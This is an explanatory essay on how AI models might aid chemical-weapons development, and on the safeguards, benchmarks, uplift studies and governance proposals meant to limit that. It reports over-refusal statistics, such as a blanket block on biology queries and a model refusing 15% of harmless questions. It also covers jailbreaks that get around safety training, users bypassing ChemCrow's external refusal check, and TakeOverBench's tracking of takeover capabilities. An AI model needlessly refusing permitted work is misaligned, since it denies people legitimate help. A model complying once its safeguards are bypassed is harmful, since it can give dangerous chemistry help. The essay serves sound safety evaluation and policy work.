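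The review describes two ways such answers go wrong. A model may invent a plausible-sounding reaction or safety procedure. It may also give outdated advice, because chemists discover new hazards and governments change the rules after its training data end. The OPCW likewise counts accidents and ignorance as possible causes of misuse.

Developers would like malicious users to learn as little as possible about what makes a substance dangerous, but uninformed users need to know it to stay safe, so it is hard to guard against both risks at once.

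### Bleach and the limits of safeguards

In their review, Jablonka and his co-authors illustrate the problem using bleach, which is harmless enough in ordinary use but hazardous when mixed with certain other substances. One proposed safeguard is unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a trained model. Removing the knowledge of why bleach can be dangerous would require removing facts about what it reacts with, and without those facts the model could not warn someone about to mix two cleaning products. Unlearning may also make the model worse at legitimate chemistry, and Jablonka and his co-authors know of no agreed way to balance safety against usefulness.

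A developer can instead leave the knowledge in place and block risky requests, but context makes this difficult too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries. It had relaxed the block by Fable 5.1. R&D World reports that the new safeguards interrupt harmless elementary biology and medical requests 85% less often than the original ones did. Anthropic did not publish how many such requests the safeguards still interrupt, so users cannot tell from the figure how often to expect a wrongful refusal.

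Alignment training, which rewards a model for behaving as people want, makes harmful answers less common. Jablonka and his co-authors doubt that it carries over to unfamiliar dangers. A model may refuse to help with a known toxin but still suggest the chemicals someone could use to make it. Users also keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training.

Red-teaming finds weaknesses only once a model exists, and it depends on people thinking of the right tests. Chemistry has so many substances and reactions that they are likely to miss some. Chemistry agents have a related weakness. ChemCrow, an agent that plans and carries out syntheses, refuses requests for known controlled substances, but He and colleagues found that the refusals came from a check outside the model and that users could bypass it.

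The preprint also covers interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model's internal computations lead to its output. If researchers could find dangerous knowledge inside a model, they might be able to change it precisely. Jablonka and his co-authors cite an international assessment in which Bengio and colleagues concluded that the tools were not yet reliable enough for this. The published chapter does not include interpretability in its list of existing approaches.

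Despite these objections, a safeguard that stops most careless attempts is worth having, even if a skilled attacker can defeat it. The objections do show why Jablonka and his co-authors want rules as well as technical fixes.

### From narrow rules to a world body

They first propose that regulators concentrate on "advanced chemical models" and leave other chemical AI alone, so as not to burden low-risk research. The preprint's main example is a model trained on particularly sensitive chemical data that are not widely accessible. This definition misses much of the problem they describe, because most of the models whose misuse they discuss are general-purpose, and a developer could build such a model without secret chemical data.

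The published definition is broader, covering models trained on sensitive synthesis data, systems that can plan syntheses autonomously and agents that can control a laboratory. This is an improvement because it is based on what a system can do as well as on its training data. But the class may no longer be narrow. Jablonka and his co-authors do not say how well a system must plan to qualify, and general-purpose models have become much better at planning since they wrote the paper, so a strict reading could now include the leading chatbots.

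Jablonka and his co-authors want chemistry-specific safeguards for such systems. A program would check each answer against databases of controlled substances, assess whether the request has a legitimate purpose, look for suspicious patterns in questions about ingredients, and keep records for later investigation. Research institutions would set up review committees modelled on those for biosafety. A committee would examine a project before researchers let an AI system plan and carry out syntheses by itself, screen large numbers of compounds for biological activity, or explore a new class of chemicals without expert oversight.

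The OPCW's experts discuss some similar ideas. They suggest that sellers of synthesis-planning software could verify their users and run "red-flag" tests before release to find out whether a model could significantly help with serious misuse. This approach comes from work on biological models, and the OPCW says only that a similar one may be relevant to chemistry. The experts also want a list of warning signs for governments, such as unusual patterns of queries, though a curious student could easily produce some of the same signs.

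Jablonka and his co-authors also make much broader proposals. They call for an International Artificial Intelligence Oversight organisation (IAIO), which would include AI researchers and set common standards across countries. They distrust self-regulation because companies have conflicts of interest and compete with one another. They also criticise government efforts, saying that national AI safety institutes may put domestic interests first and that the European Union's AI Act may not capture the dual-use nature of chemical models.

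Under the preprint's proposal, the IAIO could require prior approval for high-risk AI research, including projects aimed at artificial general intelligence. It would enforce its standards through national laws that allow international trade in AI products only if the IAIO has certified them. The authors model this on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, which link market access to compliance. Developers would also have to publish their red-teaming results and submit to outside audits for high-stakes uses.

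The preprint describes an IAIO that would certify AI products in general, which would bring back the burden on harmless research that the narrow rule was meant to avoid. The narrow and broad proposals could be compatible if the IAIO certified only advanced chemical models. The authors do not explain who would decide which products are exempt, or what would happen if a leading AI power stayed outside the agreement.

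No existing body has the power to do this work either. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though its experts think it could contribute to certification standards. They also recommend monitoring, contact with software companies and training for governments.

Publication and audits look easier to achieve. Anthropic already publishes its conclusions about chemical and biological risk. For Mythos 5, the outside evaluator METR tested a different claim, about the model's ability to do AI research. But MCNAIR still asks Anthropic to commission independent assessments of chemical and biological risk and to run more tests with human participants.

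### Safety and open data

Jablonka's group has also released a lot of chemical data, including the ChemPile. The preprint's definition of an advanced chemical model would not obviously cover a model trained on this data, since much of it was already public. The group can therefore support both the narrow rule and open data without contradicting itself. Releasing the data also lets outsiders check the group's results.

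But it does make some of the proposed safeguards harder to enforce. A company can refuse requests and keep logs when people use a model on its servers, but not once they have downloaded the model and run it privately. OPCW notes that people can already run some open-source synthesis tools this way. Jablonka and his co-authors end the preprint's safety chapter by asking whether AI's role in science should perhaps be "deliberately constrained", but they do not apply the question to their own releases.

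*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* also calls for a community effort to collect far more chemical data, because existing datasets contain few failed experiments and little of the reasoning behind routine laboratory tasks. Such records would help models plan experiments and solve problems. But according to the paper's safety chapter, the need for tacit knowledge still limits misuse, and these records would put some of that knowledge into writing. Jablonka and his co-authors do not discuss whether some of the records should remain private.

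## Can a chemistry test measure the risk of chemical weapons?

TakeOverBench is a website that tracks how close AI systems are to being able to take control from humans. The campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched it in January 2026. The site covers nine dangerous capabilities, with one benchmark for each. The benchmark for "chemical weapons development" is the Jena group's ChemBench. The top score on the site's *ChemBench* page is 66%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

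TakeOverBench chose ChemBench mostly for practical reasons. ChemBench is about chemistry and has a leaderboard that the site describes as regularly updated. The site considered three other tests. The chemistry part of WMDP is old, and scores on it show signs of reaching their ceiling. LabBench has no public leaderboard, and ChemSafetyBench covers only outdated models and restricts access to its data. These reasons don't establish that a ChemBench score tracks the ability to develop chemical weapons, which the site defines as designing routes to chemical agents, giving usable instructions, discovering new toxic compounds and speeding up production.

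The leaderboard has also proved less useful than the site's makers hoped. By their own count, the top score had gone 13 months without an update. Some entries are hard to believe. GPT-4 ranks below the older GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 is listed at 1%, perhaps because the scoring program could not read its answers. An indicator like this can stay flat while models improve a great deal.

When a reader of *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* asked whether a score of 100% would mean a takeover, Otto (2026) replied "Not really", because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to take over. For chemistry, knowing the threshold would not be enough, because a high ChemBench score is evidence of weapons risk only if exam knowledge carries over to practical steps, and if the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere and would actually help someone who asked.

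### From exam answers to practical steps

Most of ChemBench is ordinary chemistry, so a closer test of weapons risk would cover hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its chemistry part originally had 412 multiple-choice questions, and developers now use a version with 408. The question writers worked from a list of the stages of an attack, from obtaining materials to deployment. Experts then removed anything sensitive, so the test covers knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Almost a third of the original chemistry questions (130) are classed as general knowledge.

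Li and colleagues checked whether such questions are a good stand-in for dangerous ones by giving two models 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions. The team did not run this check for chemistry.

Even if the stand-in is good, the test is better at ruling out danger than at detecting it. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, as Li and colleagues explain, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

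Strong models now score far above the 25% expected from guessing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives chemistry scores for four models with public weights, from 64.6% for CWM, a coding model, to 76.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. All four exceed the expert score of 43.3% on which, according to osint4cbrne, a 2025 risk framework based its warning line for chemistry. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 85.3% for Grok 4.6 and 87.3% for its predecessor, Grok 4.5. The difference is about eight questions, too few to show that the newer model knows less.

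xAI, the company that develops Grok, nevertheless draws a reassuring conclusion. It reports that Grok 4.6 falls below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, and takes this as a sign of limited uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model, for someone already trained. TakeOverBench uses a chemistry score as an alarm, and xAI uses one as part of its reassurance. Both need an account of how a score translates into what a person could do. By Li and colleagues' reasoning only a low score would reassure, and 85.3% is not low.

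A test of laboratory safety shows that exam knowledge can fail to carry over even to written scenarios. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended questions. GPT-4o answered 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. Fifty people, mostly students with safety training, averaged 65.52% on a sample of the questions, though they had to answer from memory. But when models had to name the hazards in a scenario themselves, none scored above 70%. In one example, a technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gas, next to a stack of cardboard boxes. The model named the obstructed exit as a hazard but not the gas.

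These models are now old, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap. The result still matters for ChemBench and WMDP, because both consist mostly or entirely of multiple-choice questions. Practical work requires a lot of noticing problems that nobody has pointed out, which is harder than recognising a correct answer among four options.

Researchers disagree about how much the need for practical skill protects against misuse. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes succeed without expert training. However, his attack took place years before chatbots existed, so he relied on other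 sources. If written instructions can be enough, a model's knowledge is more dangerous in itself, but the model may also add less to what is already available.

### What a model adds to a search engine

An uplift study measures that addition directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use ordinary tools such as web search, and the other can also use a language model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

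In a made-up example, 100 people without a chemistry degree try to plan a harmless synthesis and solve the problems that come up. Of the 50 with web search alone, 10 succeed. Of the 50 who also have a model, 15 succeed. The success rates are 20% and 30%, an uplift of 10 percentage points. But in groups this small, chance could produce such a difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, so the model might have no effect or might more than double the success rate. Larger groups would narrow the range but cost much more than running a benchmark.

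ChemBench cannot give this number because it compared chemists with models, whereas an uplift study compares people who have a model with people who do not. A model might score twice as high as a chemist and still add little for someone who can look up the same facts. It might also score lower than an expert but help a beginner a great deal by finding the mistake that had stopped their work.

Uplift studies are also limited, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a chemical weapon. They must choose a harmless task and assume that success at it predicts success at the dangerous one. A study confined to planning also does not test laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about biology: AI can give sophisticated guidance but cannot yet replace the materials and physical experiments. Of these methods,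 an uplift study still comes closest to assessing the risk, because it measures what people achieve.

There is little evidence for chemistry. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 concerned biological threats, and the newer study of novices that osint4cbrne cites used computer-based biology tasks, so neither gives a figure for chemistry.

### Knowing and refusing

A model could have the knowledge to help with a weapon and still refuse. ChemBench counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and xAI ran WMDP without the safeguards that protect the released model. Removing the safeguards makes sense for testing a model's knowledge, but the score then doesn't measure what an ordinary user could get from the released model. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused all of the dangerous chemistry requests in a separate internal test.

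*ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests both knowledge and refusal, using more than 30,000 prompts about roughly 1,700 chemicals. Some prompts ask about a substance's properties, others whether a use of it is allowed, and others how to make it. When a prompt asks how to make a substance, GPT-4o picks out the chemicals named in the answer, an external tool looks up their hazards, and GPT-4o then scores the answer's safety. GPT-4o also scores the answer's quality.

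Even the best models of the time did little better than guessing on questions about properties and permitted uses. Rewording the synthesis requests to get around safety training produced more unsafe answers, but it also tended to make the answers worse. A benchmark that counts only refusals would not measure this drop in quality. Wrong answers make a jailbroken model less useful to an attacker, though they may make it more dangerous to a curious student.

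In *SafeSci*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things a safety score can measure, safety knowledge and safety risk. Safety knowledge is what a model should know, such as whether a compound is flammable or what first aid to give after exposure. Safety risk covers requests it should decline, such as a request for instructions for making a chemical weapon. A high knowledge score and a high refusal rate on risk questions are both desirable. Their benchmark has about 250,000 questions in seven fields, and they tested 24 models on random samples of 3,000 questions.

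The following results are for models from late 2025. The last column is for biology, and the others are for chemistry.

| Model | Knowledge questions correct | Knowledge questions refused | Risky requests refused | Risky biology requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 15% | 92% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 75% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 73% | 4% | 54% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 8% | 68% | 87% |
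| Grok 4.1 (reasoning) | 56% | 7% | 78% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-Mini scored the same on this measure of knowledge, but GPT-5-Mini refused more than three times as many risky chemistry requests. A knowledge score therefore cannot show whether a model would help with such requests. Gemini 3 Pro did best on both knowledge and refusing risky requests, but it also refused 15% of the harmless questions. Zhu and colleagues' text and tables are inconsistent about another model, Intern-S1, so their rankings may not be fully reliable.

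When the team fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar material, its chemistry knowledge score rose from 52% to 77% and its refusal rate for risky chemistry requests rose from 37% to 83%. A developer can therefore teach a model more chemistry and still make it refuse more risky requests. But in biology, the same training raised refusals and lowered the knowledge score, probably because the model had learned to refuse too broadly.

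People can also disagree about which chemistry knowledge is risky. Zhu and colleagues' rule is that a model should not refuse to give information that anyone can find on public websites, so their chemistry knowledge questions include about 8,000 on working backwards from a harmful compound to its starting materials. A high score on first aid is good news, but a high score on these questions is harder to judge, because the same knowledge could help a chemist avoid making something toxic by accident or help someone make it deliberately. The team found that experts in various fields disagreed about how to classify particular questions.

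ChemBench has the same ambiguity. Its questions on toxicity and safety test knowledge that makes a model a better adviser, but TakeOverBench includes those scores in its indicator for weapons development. If a developer taught a model more about handling hazardous substances safely, the indicator could rise even though the risk had not.

### Is biology a good stand-in for chemistry?

TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page tracks biological weapons with a specialised virology test, but chemical weapons with a general chemistry test. Many developers put both kinds of weapon in one category. Anthropic does so in its thresholds, and osint4cbrne reports that OpenAI does too and uses biological tests as the indicator for both.

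xAI's documents show how biology can dominate such a category. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) mentions "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus", although WMDP also covers chemistry. The Grok 4.6 card has a joint chapter on biological and chemical capabilities with seven sets of tests, and WMDP is the only one with a chemistry part. xAI does report refusals for the two fields separately.

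The argument for giving biology priority is that pathogens are contagious, so the worst case is far worse than with chemical weapons. osint4cbrne calls this reasoning defensible but argues that it leaves chemical risks undertested, because the two kinds of weapon need different ingredients, supply chains and production methods. The post attributes this criticism to the OPCW's report of March 2026, but cites an independent commentary from November 2025 for the bluntest version. This evidence is not enough to credit the criticism to the OPCW.

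In the SafeSci results, GPT-5.2 refused 75% of the risky biology requests but only 16% of the chemistry ones, so testing it on biology alone would have led people to badly overestimate its caution in chemistry. GPT-5-Mini showed the opposite pattern, refusing a larger share of the chemistry requests. The knowledge gap between two models can also depend on the subject. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Qwen3-Coder scored five percentage points higher than CWM on WMDP's biology questions but only about one point higher on chemistry, well within the margin of error.

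The two sides are partly answering different questions. The size of the worst case is a good reason to spend more on preventing biological attacks, but not a reason to expect a biology score to predict what a model can do, or will refuse to do, in chemistry. A developer can give biology priority and still test chemistry separately. Multiple-choice and refusal tests would cost little, while uplift studies would cost considerably more.

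Separate chemistry tests would also need different content. Questions about a fixed list of dangerous substances show whether a model recognises them, but the danger also depends on whether it can plan a synthesis, work out why one failed and adapt it to a larger scale. osint4cbrne also calls for a test on which a high score would be welcome, because it would measure how well a model helps defenders find signs of a weapons programme in public material such as customs records and satellite images.
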